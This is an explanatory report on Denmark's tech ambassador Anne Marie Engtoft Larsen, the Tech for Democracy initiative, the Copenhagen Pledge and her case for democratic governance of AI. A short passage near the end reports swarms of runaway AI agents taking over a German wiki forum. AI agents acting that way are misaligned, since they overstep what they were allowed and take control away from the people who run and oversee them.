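# Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen on democratic governance of AI and the Tech for Democracy initiative

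## Denmark's tech ambassador and the origins of Tech for Democracy

Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen, who has since taken the surname Meldgaard, is a Danish political economist. She was Denmark's tech ambassador from 2020 until August 2026, representing the Danish government to technology companies and in international talks on technology. Denmark was the first country to create such a post, in 2017, and its foreign ministry called the wider effort TechPlomacy. Engtoft Larsen used the post to argue that elected governments, rather than companies, should decide how artificial intelligence and other digital technology enter society.

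Tech for Democracy began in Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen's second year in office. *The Tech for Democracy initiative*, by Denmark's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes a Danish-led effort that brings together governments, international organisations, the tech industry and civil society to make technology work for democracy and human rights. Diplomats call this approach multistakeholder because governments do not act alone. The initiative's framework is the Copenhagen Pledge, a voluntary text of principles and commitments. Action Coalitions, groups of organisations from several sectors, did most of the practical work, and each took on one problem.

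### Why Denmark created the post

Anders Samuelsen, then foreign minister, announced the plan in January 2017. According to The Local's *Denmark names first ever digital ambassador for Silicon Valley role* (2017), he said that companies like Google, Apple and Microsoft "affect Denmark just as much as entire countries". Vanian's *Denmark to Appoint a ‘Silicon Valley Ambassador’* (2017) presented the decision as a sign that countries were starting to treat tech companies like nation states.

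Samuelsen's own reasoning, set out in HuffPost's *TechPlomacy*, was broader. He noted that some tech companies had market values above the GDP of most nations. (The comparison is loose, since market value is the price of a whole company and GDP is one year's output.) He expected Denmark to agree with such companies on some things and disagree on others, as it does with foreign governments, and thought both were good reasons to talk. He also wanted Danish embassies to feed knowledge about technology into policy at home, on subjects from drones and data protection to health care and the labour market. He thought Denmark had something to offer, since it had come first in the European Commission's digital economy index for 2016, though it also had too few IT specialists and a negative balance in online trade. The people he wanted to talk to included start-ups, universities, cities and civil society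 groups, in Shenzhen as well as Silicon Valley.

On 26 May 2017 the government appointed Casper Klynge, then its ambassador to Indonesia, to the post. The analysis behind the post was that the tech giants had become something like states. The Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS), a research institute in Copenhagen, judged that the first years went badly. According to DIIS's *Denmark's 'techplomacy' efforts should confront inequalities*, the companies did not want diplomatic relations, and Danish diplomats could not get access to their leaders. The institute also thought the early ambitions were far too broad for a foreign service of Denmark's reach.

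### What the ambassador can and cannot do

The office has staff in Copenhagen and Silicon Valley. In *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark describes two sides of the office's work. It acts as an embassy to companies, raising issues on the government's behalf, passing on concerns and building relationships. It also tries to shape the international agenda on technology through the EU, NATO, the UN and agreements with individual governments. Denmark and Australia lead a network of cyber and tech ambassadors, and more than 30 countries attend its annual retreat in Silicon Valley.

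The ministry reports its clearest results in coalition-building. In its 2024 strategy, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark (2024) takes credit for leading the push for an EU digital diplomacy, which all 27 member states backed and EU ministers adopted in July 2022. The EU then opened an office in San Francisco. This is the ministry's own account, and other governments may describe the division of labour differently, but the EU did make these decisions, and Denmark could not have made them alone.

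The ambassador cannot make law. That power belongs to the Danish parliament and, for much of the digital economy, now to the EU. Jovan Kurbalija, a former diplomat who directs the non-profit DiploFoundation, told Euronews Next that "Denmark cannot negotiate AI rules with the tech companies" because that is the EU's responsibility. He named cybersecurity as the one area where EU countries can still make their own rules. The ambassador also cannot compel a company to do anything. She can ask for a meeting, but the company can decline, which is roughly what DIIS found had happened in the first phase.

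The ministry does not dispute this. It wrote in 2024 that setting the rules for technology "remains a political responsibility", and that talks with companies should complement Danish and European legislation. The post can therefore have influence only through ministers who vote on EU law, allied governments, or companies that care what Denmark thinks of them. It is hard to tell how many companies do. The ministry's press list, *TechPlomacy in the news*, includes an August 2021 headline from the Danish newspaper *Politiken* in which tech giants declare that they listen when Denmark speaks, but a company can easily say that without acting on it.

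### Engtoft Larsen's appointment and the 2021 strategy

Klynge left at the beginning of 2020, and in August the government chose Engtoft Larsen to succeed him. At 33, she was the youngest ambassador in Danish history, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Denmark to get new tech ambassador*. She was based in Silicon Valley but had a global brief, and ScandAsia's *The Danish Embassy in China* (2020) reported that the Danish embassy in Beijing introduced her to its audience within days.

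She came to the post from outside the diplomatic service. From 2017 to 2020 she worked in Geneva at the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting. She led its work on global public goods and the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", the Forum's name for the current wave of digital and biological technology. According to AICD's *Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard*, her task was to get technology companies, governments and civil society to remove barriers to the responsible spread of new technology. Tech for Democracy has a similar task. Before joining the Forum, she studied at Copenhagen Business School and the London School of Economics, spent four years helping to run an innovation house for students in Copenhagen, and co-founded Democratic Capital, a network that presses customer-owned pension funds, insurers and energy companies to invest sustainably, according to the World Economic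 Forum's profile *Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen*.

Jeppe Kofod, who was foreign minister by then, tied her appointment to a change of course. Denmark should shape the digital future by its own values "and not the other way around", he told the Copenhagen Post, and this required a new strategy. He launched that strategy on 2 February 2021, to run until 2023. It had three pillars:

- Responsibility: the big tech companies should live up to their social responsibility.
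- Democracy: they should uphold democracy, and global digital rules should rest on democratic values and human rights.
- Security: technology should support the security of Danish citizens.

Throughout, the strategy held that the rights and laws that apply offline should also apply online, according to the ministry's launch statement in ScandAsia's *Denmark launches new strategy for ‘TechPlomacy’*. It also committed Denmark to work with like-minded countries, companies and organisations, and to press its case within the EU and NATO, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *Denmark’s Tech Diplomacy Strategy* (2021).

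DIIS noticed that the ministry had given the word TechPlomacy less prominence and taken a sharper tone towards the companies. The institute attributed this to a wider loss of faith in Silicon Valley after the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consulting firm had used the data of millions of Facebook users for political advertising, and after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. It welcomed the new tone but questioned whether the plan was too broad. It advised the ministry to pick one priority, the inequalities that technology makes worse, and to stop mixing political criticism of big companies with sales work for Danish ones.

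Denmark's Ministry of Foreign Affairs measured itself against numbered indicators. Two of those listed in the ministry's *Democracy* are concrete proposals for an EU foreign policy on technology and a stronger transatlantic dialogue. A foreign ministry can deliver both even if no company changes its conduct.

### The white paper on big tech

While the foreign ministry was talking to companies, the Danish Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs was working out what it wanted to require of them. On 1 June 2021 it published a white paper, *Towards a better social contract with big tech* (2021). The government used the term "big tech" for companies, such as Facebook and Amazon, that have great social influence, a dominant market position and a business based on collecting huge amounts of data.

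Its argument starts from that business model. The companies gather data about their users and, through cookies and so-called shadow profiles, about people who do not use their services. Some sell this information to advertisers. They also use artificial intelligence and behavioural psychology to hold users' attention for as long as they can, which the government argued can lead people into echo chambers and extremist content. It cited an estimate from an internal Facebook memo that 64 per cent of approaches to extremist groups came through algorithmic recommendations. Neither users nor authorities could see why a platform promoted one item above another. The government conceded that Danes had for years more or less accepted such problems as part of progress, and it now proposed to regulate the platform economy as states had regulated earlier new kinds of business.

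The evidence is stronger for some claims than for others. On children, for example, the ministry cited a study that found a small but statistically significant correlation between heavy screen use and severe dissatisfaction. A few paragraphs later it wrote that screen time "affects" young people's mental well-being, a causal claim that a correlation does not establish.

The first of the nine principles that follow is that business models must be subject to democratic frameworks. The next seven call for a safe childhood with a balance between screens and the physical world, support for democratic debate, more responsibility for content, fair pay for media and creative work, protection of workers on digital platforms, taxation of tech companies on the same footing as other companies, and fair competition. The last is that democratic governments must set the framework for big tech, "not the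 other way around", a phrase Kofod had also used when he appointed Engtoft Larsen.

The government offered the white paper as a proposal for debate, not a law, and said it did not have all the answers, including on how to remove illegal content while respecting freedom of expression. It wanted regulation within the decade and expected much of it to come from the EU and from cooperation with like-minded countries, above all the United States. It also invited the companies into the discussion and quoted Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg in favour of "major regulation" of large platforms. The white paper set out the rules Denmark wanted, while the ambassador's office looked for people abroad who might support them.

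### How Tech for Democracy began

The initiative was called Tech for Democracy well before its official launch. On 25 June 2021, three and a half weeks after the white paper, Engtoft Larsen was on the conference programme of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, to present the initiative and Denmark's other work with allies on the subject. The Atlantic Council's *Lightning talk* (2021), which announced the session, described Tech for Democracy as an initiative of the Danish government.

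The initiative launched publicly in November. Partner organisations first held the Days of Action, a week of events from 8 to 12 November. DIPD, a Danish institute that supports political parties and democracy abroad, contributed three events, one of them online on 11 November. On 18 November, the foreign ministry held a large virtual conference, where it launched the Copenhagen Pledge and opened a Year of Action. More than 200 governments, civil society organisations and companies went on to sign the pledge. The Year of Action was meant to turn ideas and visions into "concrete actions and solutions", as DIIS's *Tech for democracy* puts it. The Action Coalitions grew out of this. The following May, one of them, on responsible technology, held a consultation at the Danish Institute for Human Rights (*Copenhagen Consultation*, 2022).

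DIPD (2021) and APC (2021), an international network of internet rights groups, announced the initiative's aims in nearly identical words, presumably the ministry's own. One aim was to hold governments and tech companies accountable for their digital responsibility, though "accountable" is a strong word for a voluntary programme. The other was to help civil society use technology as a force for change instead of mainly having to defend itself against it.

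Tech for Democracy was a Danish foreign ministry programme under the political responsibility of the minister, Kofod. DIPD credits the foreign minister with the initiative, APC and the Danish Institute for Human Rights credit the ministry, and DIIS credits the Danish government and authorities. The ministry directed enquiries to a Tech for Democracy project group among its own staff. Engtoft Larsen, the government's envoy on the subject, was one of the people who spoke for the initiative, and she presented it abroad. Her earlier work at the Forum makes it likely that she helped design it, but none of these organisations describes it as hers.

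Denmark timed the Copenhagen conference around the first Summit for Democracy, an online meeting of governments that President Joe Biden hosted on 9 and 10 December 2021. The conference took place exactly three weeks before the summit opened, and DIIS calls Tech for Democracy Denmark's "flagship multistakeholder contribution" to it. On the summit's first day, Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen (2021), in *Tale til Summit for Democracy den 9. december 2021*, borrowed from the Danish writer Hal Koch the idea that democracy is a conversation before it is a system of government. She complained that large tech companies increasingly set the stage for that conversation, sometimes with more regard for reach than for free speech. On the second day, in *Tale til Summit for Democracy den 10. december 2021*, she asked how to make technology work for democracy and not against it, which is the question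 the Copenhagen Pledge was meant to answer.

### The 2024 strategy and a change of post

The strategy that followed in 2024 no longer has a separate pillar for democracy. Its four priorities are dialogue with the industry about geopolitics, responsible governance of new technologies, security cooperation, and global norms and partnerships. Most of the work on digital rights falls under the last of these. The ministry still asks companies to take more social responsibility, protect children and open up their algorithms. But it also wants Europe to build technology, writing that "it is not enough to be those who make the rules" while the United States and China race for control of critical technologies. Engtoft Larsen told Euronews Next that the aim was to make Europe a "tech superpower", and complained that start-ups still faced 27 separate markets there.

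Artificial intelligence and quantum technology became the main priorities. On AI, the ministry planned to promote Danish priorities in international forums and in talks with the leading companies, help strengthen the EU's global influence, and hire a specialist with in-depth knowledge of the technology. It wanted norms and standards to address both short-term and long-term systemic risks. It also promised to help Danish tech companies export and to attract foreign investment, contrary to DIIS's advice on mixing politics and commerce. There is a case for the ministry's choice, since Europe has less bargaining power when it writes the rules for AI if it buys the technology from abroad. But the choice also means that the same diplomats have to criticise one group of companies and promote another.

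Engtoft Larsen left the post in August 2026. An organisation chart from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark (2026), with a file date of 5 August, still lists her as head of the Techplomacy unit, but the ministry's chart of 21 August (2026) lists Louise Lund Henneberg as acting head. By 3 September Engtoft Larsen was chief commercial officer of Sparrow Quantum, a Danish quantum technology company, and in an interview for Computerworld's *Dansk kvante-virksomhed* (2026) she called for more Danish and European investment and warned of foreign takeovers. The World Economic Forum's *Anne Marie Meldgaard* profile gives her new title, but its biography still describes her as tech ambassador. Henneberg is a career diplomat who previously led the ministry's international quantum team. A conference biography, V2 Security's *Louise Lund Henneberg*, gives her title as acting deputy director in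 the ambassador's office, which suggests that Denmark had not yet appointed a new tech ambassador.

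## Engtoft Larsen's case for democratic control of technology and AI

Engtoft Larsen set out her own views most fully in two interviews. The first appeared in the Bertelsmann Foundation's *Democracy Needs Tech Support* in December 2022. The second appeared the following April in *A Conversation with Denmark's Tech Ambassador* (Hendrix, 2023). In it, Courtney Radsch, a research fellow at the UCLA School of Law, pressed her on whether governments could keep up with AI.

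### From company power to government limits

She begins with the influence of technology companies, which she compares with states, as Samuelsen did in 2017. She told Radsch that some of them now shape Danish markets, democracy and values more than any traditional country does. But nobody can "elect them or un-elect them", so they lack a country's legitimacy. She also said that people at companies on the American West Coast don't go to work each morning wondering what matters most to a Dane.

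Engtoft Larsen argues that technology is not neutral, because the people who design, spread and regulate it, and those who decide who gets access, build their values into it. Radsch observed that authoritarian governments use much the same tools as democracies and differ mainly in how they govern them, and asked whether any technology was fundamentally incompatible with human rights. Engtoft Larsen named none, answering that most technologies are dual-use and that a slight change can turn a tool that protects privacy into one that undermines it. She therefore looks at how companies develop a product, whom they sell it to and what the buyers do with it.

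Engtoft Larsen told the Bertelsmann Foundation that fewer people lived in democracies than ten years earlier. She also worried about a slower decline between elections, as people lose trust in one another and in their institutions. She thought technology's numbing effect outweighed the benefit of giving everyone a voice, but she did not estimate how much of the decline technology causes. She told Radsch that the public was partly to blame, since most people would rather watch "stupid TikTok videos" than read a well-researched article. That complicates her case, because a government that restrains the platforms may also override what some of its voters choose to watch.

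Engtoft Larsen defends the slow pace of lawmaking. In April 2023 the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. All 27 member states have their own procedures, and civil society groups need time to take part. She said Europeans made the process slow so that people would have influence over it, and that they should not write such rules in days, weeks or even months.

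She concludes that elected governments must set the limits, as they do for every other industry, and that diplomats must press the companies until laws are passed. For example, the Danish minister for digitalisation was about to visit Silicon Valley to tell AI developers what Danish politicians expected of them. She also wants companies to do more than obey the law, so the diplomats' work continues after one takes effect. She had said in 2022 that regulation alone cannot save democracy, and that developers, users and governments must also believe in the same values. But an ambassador cannot compel a company, so until there is a law, companies decide how far to meet the diplomats' demands.

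Danish government policy is close to her position. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Strategy for Denmark's Tech Diplomacy* supports it with the further argument that people will keep trusting technology only if politicians set the rules.

Engtoft Larsen's complaint that nobody elected the companies also applies, to some extent, to the EU. Many companies adapt their products worldwide to European law, so people elsewhere live with rules made by lawmakers they cannot vote for. She has acknowledged the difficulty, saying in 2022 that regulating only for the good of Europeans could look selfish unless the EU also worked to raise protections elsewhere. According to Thian's *Lessons from Europe on strengthening sovereignty through GovTech innovation*, she told a panel in Davos in January 2026 that ministers from the Global South had urged Europe to keep setting standards where no others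 exist. Their support partly answers the objection, at least where voters chose those ministers.

### Caution about generative AI

When Radsch interviewed her, ChatGPT was less than five months old. Engtoft Larsen thought it was a good time to "slow down a little bit" and ask how people wanted to bring the technology into society, and she said this did not make her a Luddite. Radsch mentioned Italy's restrictions on ChatGPT and an open letter from Elon Musk and about a thousand others calling for a moratorium, but Engtoft Larsen endorsed neither. Her own examples all concern where people use AI, and she did not propose a limit on how fast companies develop it.

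Engtoft Larsen was happy for businesses to use GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, to save energy in a warehouse. She wanted much more care with welfare benefits, the law and other areas where mistakes harm people, and she accepted that governments might keep AI out of some sectors for the time being. The AI Act similarly puts heavier duties on systems for sensitive uses, which it calls high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits.

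For sensitive uses, Engtoft Larsen asked that the system explain how it reached its result and that a human being review that result. She also holds that AI should not take part at all in some cases, so someone in government has to decide that first. If a Danish municipality used AI to assess applications for sickness benefit, for example, the system might recommend refusing one. It would have to give a reason that the caseworker and the applicant could follow, such as that the doctor's note covers only four of the ten weeks claimed. The caseworker would then check the recommendation before it took effect. In a serious case a colleague might check it again, because Engtoft Larsen suggested several rounds of verification or approval for some uses. If the applicant called to complain, a person should probably answer the phone, since she said she would rather talk to a human being about matters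 such as medical records or her child's welfare.

Some of this was already law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects, and Danish authorities must give reasons when they refuse an application.

Engtoft Larsen's rules do not settle how thorough the review must be. Suppose the caseworker needs an hour to decide the claim without the system. If she checks its draft in five minutes, the municipality saves 55 minutes, but she will probably catch only the obvious errors. If she works through the whole file again, the municipality saves almost no time. The system's explanation may not help her much either, since a language model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with how it reached its recommendation.

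Radsch described a case in which police arrested an African American man to extradite him to a state he had never visited, because facial recognition software had matched him to a video. He did not know why they had arrested him. An explanation would have helped him, and a proper review might have established that he had never been to that state. But people were already involved in the decision, and apparently they trusted the match. Human review protects people only if the reviewer looks at other evidence and has the time and authority to reject the software's result.

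Danish authorities hope to save time by using AI. In 2025 a task force on artificial intelligence proposed freeing up work equivalent to 30,000 full-time public-sector posts by 2035, according to *AI og demokrati* (2026), an issue of the Danish journal *Samfundsøkonomen*. Careful review of every sensitive decision would use up part of that saving. In June 2026 the head of Latvia's AI Centre visited Copenhagen to study Denmark's use of AI in public administration and met Engtoft Larsen, among others, according to the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Head of Latvia's AI Centre explores Denmark's experience in integrating artificial intelligence* (2026).

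### Data, language and ownership

Engtoft Larsen also wants companies to change their products, for example by building AI that needs less personal data. She told Radsch that a video service does not need to know her politics or her "deepest inner secrets" to be useful. She gave the example of an age check in which a digital identity service confirms whether a website's visitor is over 18 without passing on the visitor's gender, location or purchases. When public bodies use health or social data for AI, she wants them to anonymise it securely and make sure it stays anonymous. She also defends end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message.

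Language matters to Engtoft Larsen because Denmark is small. She did not want a future in which technology works in English and Danish belongs to "the old world". Since few others would assemble Danish data for training AI, the government does so and offers it through an online platform. Greenlandic has far fewer speakers, and some companies did not offer their app stores in it, so her office made this a priority in talks with the big platforms. She conceded that there might be no strong business case for supporting small languages and appealed instead to the companies' social responsibility. She also saw some promise in using generative AI to produce artificial data where real text is scarce.

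She made the same demand about content moderation, the work of deciding which posts a platform removes. She expected the companies to have many English-speaking moderators for the 2024 US election and very few for languages that hardly anyone on the West Coast speaks. She said Danish democracy depends on moderators who understand Danish.

Radsch then asked who should own or profit from the data behind generative AI, and mentioned the difficulties that Michael Running Wolf, an indigenous technologist, had described in using indigenous culture to train it. Engtoft Larsen replied that those who supply the data should be paid, above all minorities and indigenous communities, but she doubted that they could get a fair price by bargaining with a few giant companies. News publishers had tried, and she estimated that the money platforms paid under Europe's new compensation model covered about one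 journalist per news outlet per year, too little to support a free press. She also objected to platforms deciding which news media people can see, and recalled how Meta had briefly cut off most Australian media during a dispute over payment. Still, she did not want platforms and news media to treat each other as enemies, since social media depend on journalism and journalists now depend on social media to reach the public.

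Engtoft Larsen's preferred solution is open technology. With open-source software and other digital public goods, such as data and standards that anyone may use and adapt, a community could manage its own data in its own language and build its own applications. People would then become "tech makers" rather than only takers. She admitted this might sound "a bit of a utopian idea".

Two of these demands conflict. If a community releases its language data for anyone to use, large companies can use it without paying, but if it charges them, the data is no longer fully open. The Danish government can afford to give data away because it wants companies to support Danish, but an indigenous community may need the income. Openness can also make her main demand harder to meet, because a government that wants to limit what AI does can write to five companies but cannot recall a model that thousands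 of people have already downloaded.

### Radsch's objections

Radsch doubted that there was time to regulate. She pointed out that governments had not yet worked out how to regulate social media, although the platforms had affected elections and geopolitics. Companies were already building generative AI into their services. She wondered whether governments would be left to work "around the edges".

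Engtoft Larsen answered that technology does not move by itself, "not yet at least", and that a person decides whether a patient talks to a doctor or to ChatGPT. She said people often talk about AI as a train coming at 250 miles an hour that one can only board or miss, and she saw proving them wrong as part of her job. Governments can of course regulate AI, she said, and they can set guardrails until they do.

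Radsch had asked whether the rules would come in time, but Engtoft Larsen mostly explained why they were possible. Her answer is convincing where the government is the one using AI, because a Danish minister can keep a chatbot out of the benefits office without a new EU law. Her answer is much weaker for private companies and for the millions of people who started using ChatGPT without asking permission.

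Radsch also suspected that the disagreement over privacy came from how the companies make money. Silicon Valley had pioneered what the scholar Shoshana Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism, and diplomacy might do little to change a business built on personal data. Engtoft Larsen thought this was starting to change, partly because of the GDPR. She pointed to Apple, which successfully sells privacy as a feature, but accepted that some companies still depended on detailed knowledge of their users. Apple earns most of its money from devices, though, so its success is weak evidence that a company dependent on targeted advertising could do the same.

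The objection became harder to answer when Radsch turned to generative AI, which developers train on vast amounts of material from the web. She cited research by experts inside one company, who later lost their jobs, showing that developers must give up some privacy or some accuracy. Engtoft Larsen replied with her case for caution and did not address the trade-off. Her demand for AI that knows little about its users would not resolve the trade-off, because that demand concerns the data a service collects about its users, and Radsch was asking about the data used to train the model.

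### From regulation to investment

In 2023 Engtoft Larsen described Europe as confident and ready to regulate after years of being too slow. Opponents challenged the EU's AI Act within months of its adoption in 2024, according to DataEthics' *An EU Digital Infrastructure Narrative*. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed to a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported heavy pressure from American tech companies. Engtoft Larsen had defended Europe's slow procedures because they give people a voice, but those procedures are also open to companies with large lobbying budgets.

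In July 2026 the EU amended the act through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date covers sensitive uses such as benefit decisions, and the later one covers AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates. For the sickness benefit claim, the act's own requirements on human oversight will therefore apply sixteen months later than planned, and more than four and a half years after Engtoft Larsen asked for time to write the rules. The amendment also added bans on AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which apply from December 2026.

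The delay counts against her confidence that elected politicians would use their power in time. It does not refute her view of who should decide, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to the delay, and elected politicians may change their minds.

Her own emphasis had shifted by April 2024, when the ministry launched its new strategy. She told Euronews that month that overseas companies still "determine" the landscape for Europe, even though the EU had led in regulating them. She also wanted technology to narrow the gap between the Global North and South, and expected the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared principles that UN members were about to negotiate, to become diplomats' "north star".

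In Davos in January 2026, according to Thian, she said, "We're not going to regulate ourselves to success." She argued that Europe had concentrated on rules and neglected investment. It trains more AI specialists than it keeps, and once its start-ups have been through a few rounds of funding, only American buyers have enough money to acquire them. She did not want protectionism, and said she would not buy a worse product just because it was European. She added that over the previous year the Danish government had been asking American suppliers how they could guarantee it more control and security.

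She still favored regulation, and said that rules and investment could support each other. She also said that the EU's Omnibus package, meant to simplify compliance for companies, would not "make or break" a European technology's success abroad. If lighter rules do so little for European companies, the July amendment is harder to justify, because it makes people wait longer for protection against bad decisions.

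In 2023 she already wanted people to make technology and not merely take it, but she talked then about communities and open software. By 2026 she was talking about competitive companies and the market for selling them. European companies are unelected too, but the EU can regulate one more easily than a company in California, and it would depend less on Washington, where politics had also changed. In its synopsis of *Techplomacy*, a 2026 documentary about Engtoft Larsen by Susanne Kovács, the Danish Film Institute warned that all progress was at risk under Donald Trump.

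### Concentrated power and AI agents

In both interviews, Engtoft Larsen's concern was that a few companies hold too much power and that democracy is weakening. Her concern was much the same in March 2026, when she told a Copenhagen documentary festival that "we have outsourced our collective imagination to a handful of people with similar backgrounds", according to Cineuropa's *CPH:DOX explores the use of AI in documentary filmmaking* (2026). She argued that age limits and bans on social media would not be enough, and that companies should redesign systems they had built to amplify content and hold attention. Many AI researchers also worry that people could lose control of highly capable AI systems. She did not raise this in either interview, and it was not a theme of her reported remarks in Davos or Copenhagen, though she may have discussed it elsewhere. The government's 2024 strategy,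 however, referred to long-term systemic risks from AI.

After she left office, she recommended that companies hire people who can translate between quantum technology and business, in Computerworld's *Hun har en vigtig besked til alle danske CIO'er* (7 September 2026). The same day, Computerworld reported that OpenAI had acknowledged a new case of swarms of runaway AI agents, which had taken over an obscure German wiki forum.

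AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, choosing most of the steps themselves. They complicate her claim that technology does not move by itself. The claim still holds in the sense that people build an agent, start it and decide what it may use. But she also relied on people making the important decisions along the way, and with an agent they often do not. For example, presumably nobody at OpenAI decided that its agents should take over a forum.

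This affects the safeguards she proposed. A caseworker can review a single recommendation to refuse sickness benefit. But an agent may already have requested medical records, written to the applicant's employer and closed a related case before the caseworker sees anything. Checking the final recommendation would not undo those steps. The municipality would have to limit in advance which records the agent can open and which actions it can take without approval, and staff would need to be able to stop it midway.

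## What the Copenhagen Pledge commits its signatories to

In Tech for Democracy's *The Copenhagen Pledge* (2022), which is about 500 words long, the signatories describe a problem, agree on some principles and name six areas in which they will act.

### The problem and the principles

The signatories believe that the future of democracy depends on how well people steer society's digital transformation. They think technology can make governments more transparent and bring more people into politics, but has not fully done so. They condemn states and others who exploit it for repression. They are "deeply concerned" about ways of developing, using or governing technology that conflict with human rights law, free and fair elections or an open internet.

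Unlike the Danish white paper of June 2021, which started from the business model of big tech, the pledge contains nothing about business models, market power, taxes or new laws. It condemns only those who misuse technology, so a company that earns its money from targeted advertising can sign without admitting that its own business is part of the problem. That probably made it easier to recruit the largest companies.

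The pledge repeats a principle from Denmark's 2021 strategy, that people should have the same human rights online as offline. Another principle is that governments, international organisations, civil society and companies have a "joint obligation" to use technology in a way that strengthens democracy. This is in some tension with Engtoft Larsen's view that elected governments must set the limits, because governments and companies sign the pledge as equals and nothing in it gives governments final authority.

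Engtoft Larsen told the Bertelsmann Foundation in December 2022 that the pledge had "quite strong language" on election integrity and on the slow loss of trust between elections. But the text mentions free and fair elections only once, in its list of concerns, and does not mention trust. The signatories' closest commitment on trust is a promise to contribute to open and democratic debate online.

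### The six areas of commitment

Areas 1 to 3 concern democratic institutions and public debate. Areas 4 to 6 concern civil society, including journalists, pro-democracy activists and human rights defenders. The pledge gives no examples, so those below are illustrations.

1. Applying democratic values and a human rights-based approach when designing, developing and using technology. A municipality that wants AI to help with sickness benefit claims could first carry out a human rights impact assessment, a structured check of how a product or policy may affect people's rights. If the check showed that the system wrongly refused people with mental illness more often than others, the municipality would have to fix the system or drop it.
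2. Sharing best practices and working with others on democracy online and digital governance. A city that has let residents vote online on part of its budget could publish how it did so, including which groups hardly took part, and help another city to try it.
3. Developing digital public goods for safe and respectful participation in democratic processes. The same city could release its voting software for anyone to use and adapt. The free Danish language data that Engtoft Larsen described in the interview Hendrix published are a digital public good too, but they would count here only if someone used them for a democratic purpose, such as moderating political debate in Danish.
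4. Supporting technology by and for civil society that helps protect people against human rights abuses. A company could give a human rights group secure storage for videos of police violence, with a reliable record of when and where someone filmed each one.
5. Improving the digital literacy and safety of civil society. A government could pay for a helpline for journalists who think someone has broken into their accounts.
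6. Using technology to narrow digital divides, especially for marginalised groups. A platform company could offer its app store in Greenlandic, as Engtoft Larsen's office had asked.

Some of these acts require much more of a signatory than others. A signatory can share best practice by speaking at a conference, while a serious impact assessment takes months and may lead it to drop a product. The pledge sets no minimum for any area, and work that a signatory was already doing counts as much as new work.

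### Does the pledge cover AI?

The pledge does not mention artificial intelligence by name, referring only to "digital technologies", which include AI. Denmark launched it a year before ChatGPT came out, and the general wording does not need to be amended whenever a new technology arrives. DIIS found that several signatories wanted to explore open-source AI as a building block for technologies that support democracy.

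The pledge's general wording also includes nothing specific to AI. It does not require the explanations or human review that Engtoft Larsen wanted for sensitive uses. A municipality could sign, choose area 1, let software decide on sickness benefit with hardly any review, and still argue that it was applying a human rights-based approach. The municipality's critics would have to rely on the GDPR or Danish administrative law.

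### How an organisation signed

The pledge was easy to join. GFMD's *The Copenhagen Pledge on Tech for Democracy*, a notice from a network of organisations that support journalism, listed it as open, with no deadline. Signatories filled in a survey, giving their nationality and whether they were a government, company, civil society organisation, academic institution or multilateral organisation. They then ticked as many of the six areas as they liked and described in their own words how they would fulfil their pledge.

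In the text, the signatories together pledge to do all six things, but the survey let each of them leave some out. According to DIIS, 78 percent ticked area 1, so about 44 of the 202 signatories signed a text that promises a human rights-based approach but did not select it as something they would work on. By DIIS's breakdown, they included roughly 14 companies and 10 government bodies. They may have wanted to concentrate on something else, but area 1 bears most directly on a company's own products.

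The written plans matter more than the ticks because a plan can include promises that others can check. DIIS published the plans only in anonymous, aggregated form, so readers of its report cannot tell which organisation made which promise. The public statements that some signatories issued are a better source on individual organisations.

### Microsoft's statement

Microsoft explained its decision to sign in September 2022. Its explanation, *Joining the Copenhagen Pledge*, mixes new promises with older work, and separating the two takes some care.

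Microsoft made two concrete new promises. It would launch a global media literacy campaign to encourage people to read online information more critically, and work with IFES, a non-profit that supports elections, on a project to strengthen investigative journalism about elections. It also announced that it was taking part in two Action Coalitions. The media literacy campaign was part of the coalition on information integrity in elections. The other coalition looked for ways to use technology to help civil society take part in international discussions, and Microsoft said only that it was "exploring" new ways to make those discussions more inclusive.

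The rest was already under way. Microsoft had spent several years investing in technology to secure voting through its Democracy Forward programme. It had also recently formed a Digital Threat Analysis Center to investigate online influence campaigns, and said it was committed to reporting any that targeted elections. That commitment is useful, but Microsoft did not say it had set up the centre because of the pledge, and it had commercial reasons to invest in threat intelligence.

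Even the new promises are hard to check. Microsoft gave no start date, budget or list of countries for the media literacy campaign, so a single web page would have fulfilled the promise. Microsoft also wrote that tech companies should consider democracy and people's rights when designing products, but it did not promise to change any of its own. Its survey answers may have been more precise.

GitHub, a platform on which software developers store and share code, signed separately in the same month, although Microsoft owns it. GitHub's *Why we signed the Copenhagen Pledge on Tech for Democracy* (2022) links area 1 to the company's existing content moderation policies, and area 6 to its existing efforts to keep the platform available to developers in places such as Iran. The company admitted that it had more work to do but named no new project. It also asked other signatories to be careful with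 measures that might disrupt the open internet, a request that applies mainly to governments. Companies and governments could each use the pledge to put pressure on the other.

### Who signed and what they chose

The number of signatories grew quickly once the ministry began to publicise them. WACC, an international Christian organisation that promotes communication rights, announced on 5 September 2022 that it was one of more than 110 signatories. By December Engtoft Larsen put the number at 150. DIIS later counted 202 signatories that had completed the survey.

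The signatories gave 59 nationalities, except for 19 who answered that nationality did not apply. Denmark and the United States had the most, with 24 pledges each, followed by Ghana with 14 and Kenya and Nigeria with 9 each. Thirty-five nationalities appeared only once. A listed nationality does not mean that the country's government signed. For example, five signatories were Iranian, but presumably none of them was the Iranian government.

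DIIS reports 98 civil society organisations, 65 companies and other private organisations, 33 pledges on behalf of national governments and 13 academic institutions, which add up to 209 rather than 202. The figure of 98 is probably a mistake, because DIIS also puts civil society's share at 45 percent, or 91 of the 202, which would make the total correct. However, a few organisations may have ticked two types.

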